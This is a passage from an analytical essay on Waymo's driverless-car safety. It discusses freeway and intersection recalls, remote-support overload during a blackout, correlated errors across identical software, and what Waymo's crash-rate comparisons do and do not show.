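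Waymo responded that there had been no injuries or collisions. It said in a statement that it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance, and that it was working with officials to resume (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*). Before the halt, it had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Service on ordinary streets continued. The company plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

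To lift the restriction, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The regulator is therefore another layer of protection, and a more independent one. Waymo's own operating limits depend on its judgment of what the cars can do, which seems to have been too optimistic in June, when it decided they were ready to return to freeways. The DMV can also make mistakes, but it loses no revenue when the cars stay off the freeway. It is slow, however, and acted only after repeated entries.

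The absence of collisions is only partly reassuring. Eleven entries without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision risk of up to about 24% per entry. The true risk is probably lower, but eleven entries are too few to rule out one that high.

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, over its cars' behavior at intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Cameras and lidar need a line of sight, and although radar can sometimes receive echoes from behind an obstacle, it could hardly read a hand signal. The car needs to keep the instruction in memory, because an instruction to stay put remains valid when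 a truck hides the officer. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6, before it filed the recall.

### The blackout of December 2025

A single event can also overload a safeguard by making many cars need it at once. When a power failure darkened traffic signals across San Francisco on December 20, 2025, every Waymo in the affected districts faced this unusual situation at the same time.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and the company reported afterward that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car first asked remote staff to confirm its decision, a precaution Waymo had introduced during its early deployment. During the blackout these requests surged, staff fell behind, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

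This can happen quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 cars each need help once every five hours on a normal day, which makes 100 requests an hour. Ten staff who take one minute per request can answer 600 an hour. If requests come independently, the hourly number will almost never go far above 130.

Suppose that in a blackout, each car in a fleet of 500 meets a dark signal every two minutes and asks for confirmation at 5% of them. The fleet then makes 750 requests an hour. If the staff can answer 600 an hour, the backlog grows by 150 an hour, and after one hour a car waits 15 minutes for an answer. A quarter more staff could keep up in this example, but not if the cars asked slightly more often. If they asked at 20% of signals, the company would need five times its original staff.

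No sensor caused the failure. Hiring enough staff for the worst day would be expensive, and it would be cheaper to have the cars request confirmation less often when the reason for the request is already known. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power outages so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. This reduces the load on the staff but removes a human check at some intersections, so it is a good idea only if the cars handle dark signals well without help. A blackout can also disable the mobile network, which would prevent the cars from getting confirmation at all.

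The storm of November 2026 seems to have overloaded Waymo's support staff in a similar way.

### One program in thousands of cars

Identical software makes such clusters more likely. Suppose seven human drivers approach an oddly arranged row of cones and each has an independent 1% chance of misreading it. The chance that all seven drive into the closed lane is 1 in 100 trillion. If seven cars instead run the same program, and there is a 1% chance that the program misreads this kind of arrangement, the chance that all seven drive in is 1%.

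The average number of mistakes is 0.07 in both cases, but the mistakes are spread differently. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the proportion of drivers who fail in a given situation is now either 0 or 1, which gives the largest possible variance for a given average. Real cars differ a little in position, lighting and timing, so their mistakes will not match perfectly. But seven cars entering construction lanes in one region on one day is roughly what we would expect from a shared weakness.

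Clustered mistakes can be worse than the same number of scattered ones. Fifty robotaxis stopped in the same district can block fire engines, where a single stopped car would be a nuisance. If seven cars drive into the same work zone, they put the same crew in danger seven times.

The same uniformity makes corrections faster. When a human driver learns not to drive into floodwater, other drivers learn nothing from it. After the San Antonio incident, Waymo applied its interim limits to all 3,791 affected vehicles the same day. Ordinary recalls can take months or years because owners have to bring their cars to a workshop, and many never do.

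New software takes longer to introduce than new operating limits because engineers have to find the cause and test the fix. In the first construction-zone recall, the last driverless car received the remedy 79 days after the first event in the chronology, and installation took 13 of those days. Operating limits serve as a safeguard until the fix is installed, which is probably their most valuable use.

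When every car in a fleet runs the same software, a poor correction also reaches every car. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights went off. The cars had evidently detected the bus, since they stopped for it. Waymo updated the fleet, but in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 vehicles to determine whether the update had failed, because most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place. Together with the second freeway recall, this suggests that distributing a correction is much easier than knowing that it works. Testing the new software presents the same problem as testing the old, and a rare failure may not reappear for weeks.

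### What the crash record supports

Despite so many recalls, Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers. Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes, and Rivers repeats this figure. Earlier, after more than 100 million miles, the company had reported a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries. It has since passed 200 million driverless miles.

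Waymo produces these comparisons itself. Its researchers described the method in detail in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. The study covered 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and estimated human crash rates from police records and traffic volumes in the same areas. They adjusted the human rates to reflect where the robotaxis drive most in each city, because a mile downtown is riskier than a mile in a quiet suburb.

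For crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, the estimated reduction was 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because serious crashes are rare, even among human drivers. The newer figure should be more precise because it covers several times as many miles.

The evidence is good enough to conclude that Waymo's service, as the company has operated it, causes much less serious harm per mile than human driving on comparable streets. Serious crashes are hard to hide and police record most of them, so reporting differences cannot easily explain a gap this large. A comparison by researchers without ties to the company would be better, but the method is public and Waymo's crash reports go to a regulator.

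The 2025 study left out freeways, where the closed-lane failures occurred, so its result doesn't apply to them. Waymo also suspends service in some storms, so its record excludes those hours. If the human benchmark includes driving in those storms, the comparison favors Waymo unless the analysts adjust for weather. Deaths are too rare to compare reliably on their own. Miles driven through a construction zone count as safe if the car hits no one.

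None of this shows how much redundancy contributed. The crash rate depends on the sensors, the driving software, the maps, the remote staff, the choice of roads and the absence of a human driver. Waymo told reporters that it reduces crashes caused by "human impairment, distraction, or error." Removing the human driver eliminates drunk driving and phone use at the wheel even if the car has only one kind of sensor.

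Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars have 5. If the same cars would have had 6 with cameras alone, lidar and radar prevented one crash. If they would have had 60, lidar and radar prevented 55. Both cases are consistent with a 95% reduction, and driving more miles with the full set of sensors cannot show which is true.

A comparison with another company's camera-only cars would not settle the matter either, because those cars also differ in software, maps and operating limits. A better test would be to retrain the same software to work without one kind of sensor, replay recorded drives through it, and count the hazards it detects too late. Waymo could also count how often a sensor failed on the road while the others kept detecting what mattered, and how often the path check rejected a path that would have led to a crash. These counts would measure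 each layer's contribution directly and, unlike a crash total, show how often two layers missed the same hazard.
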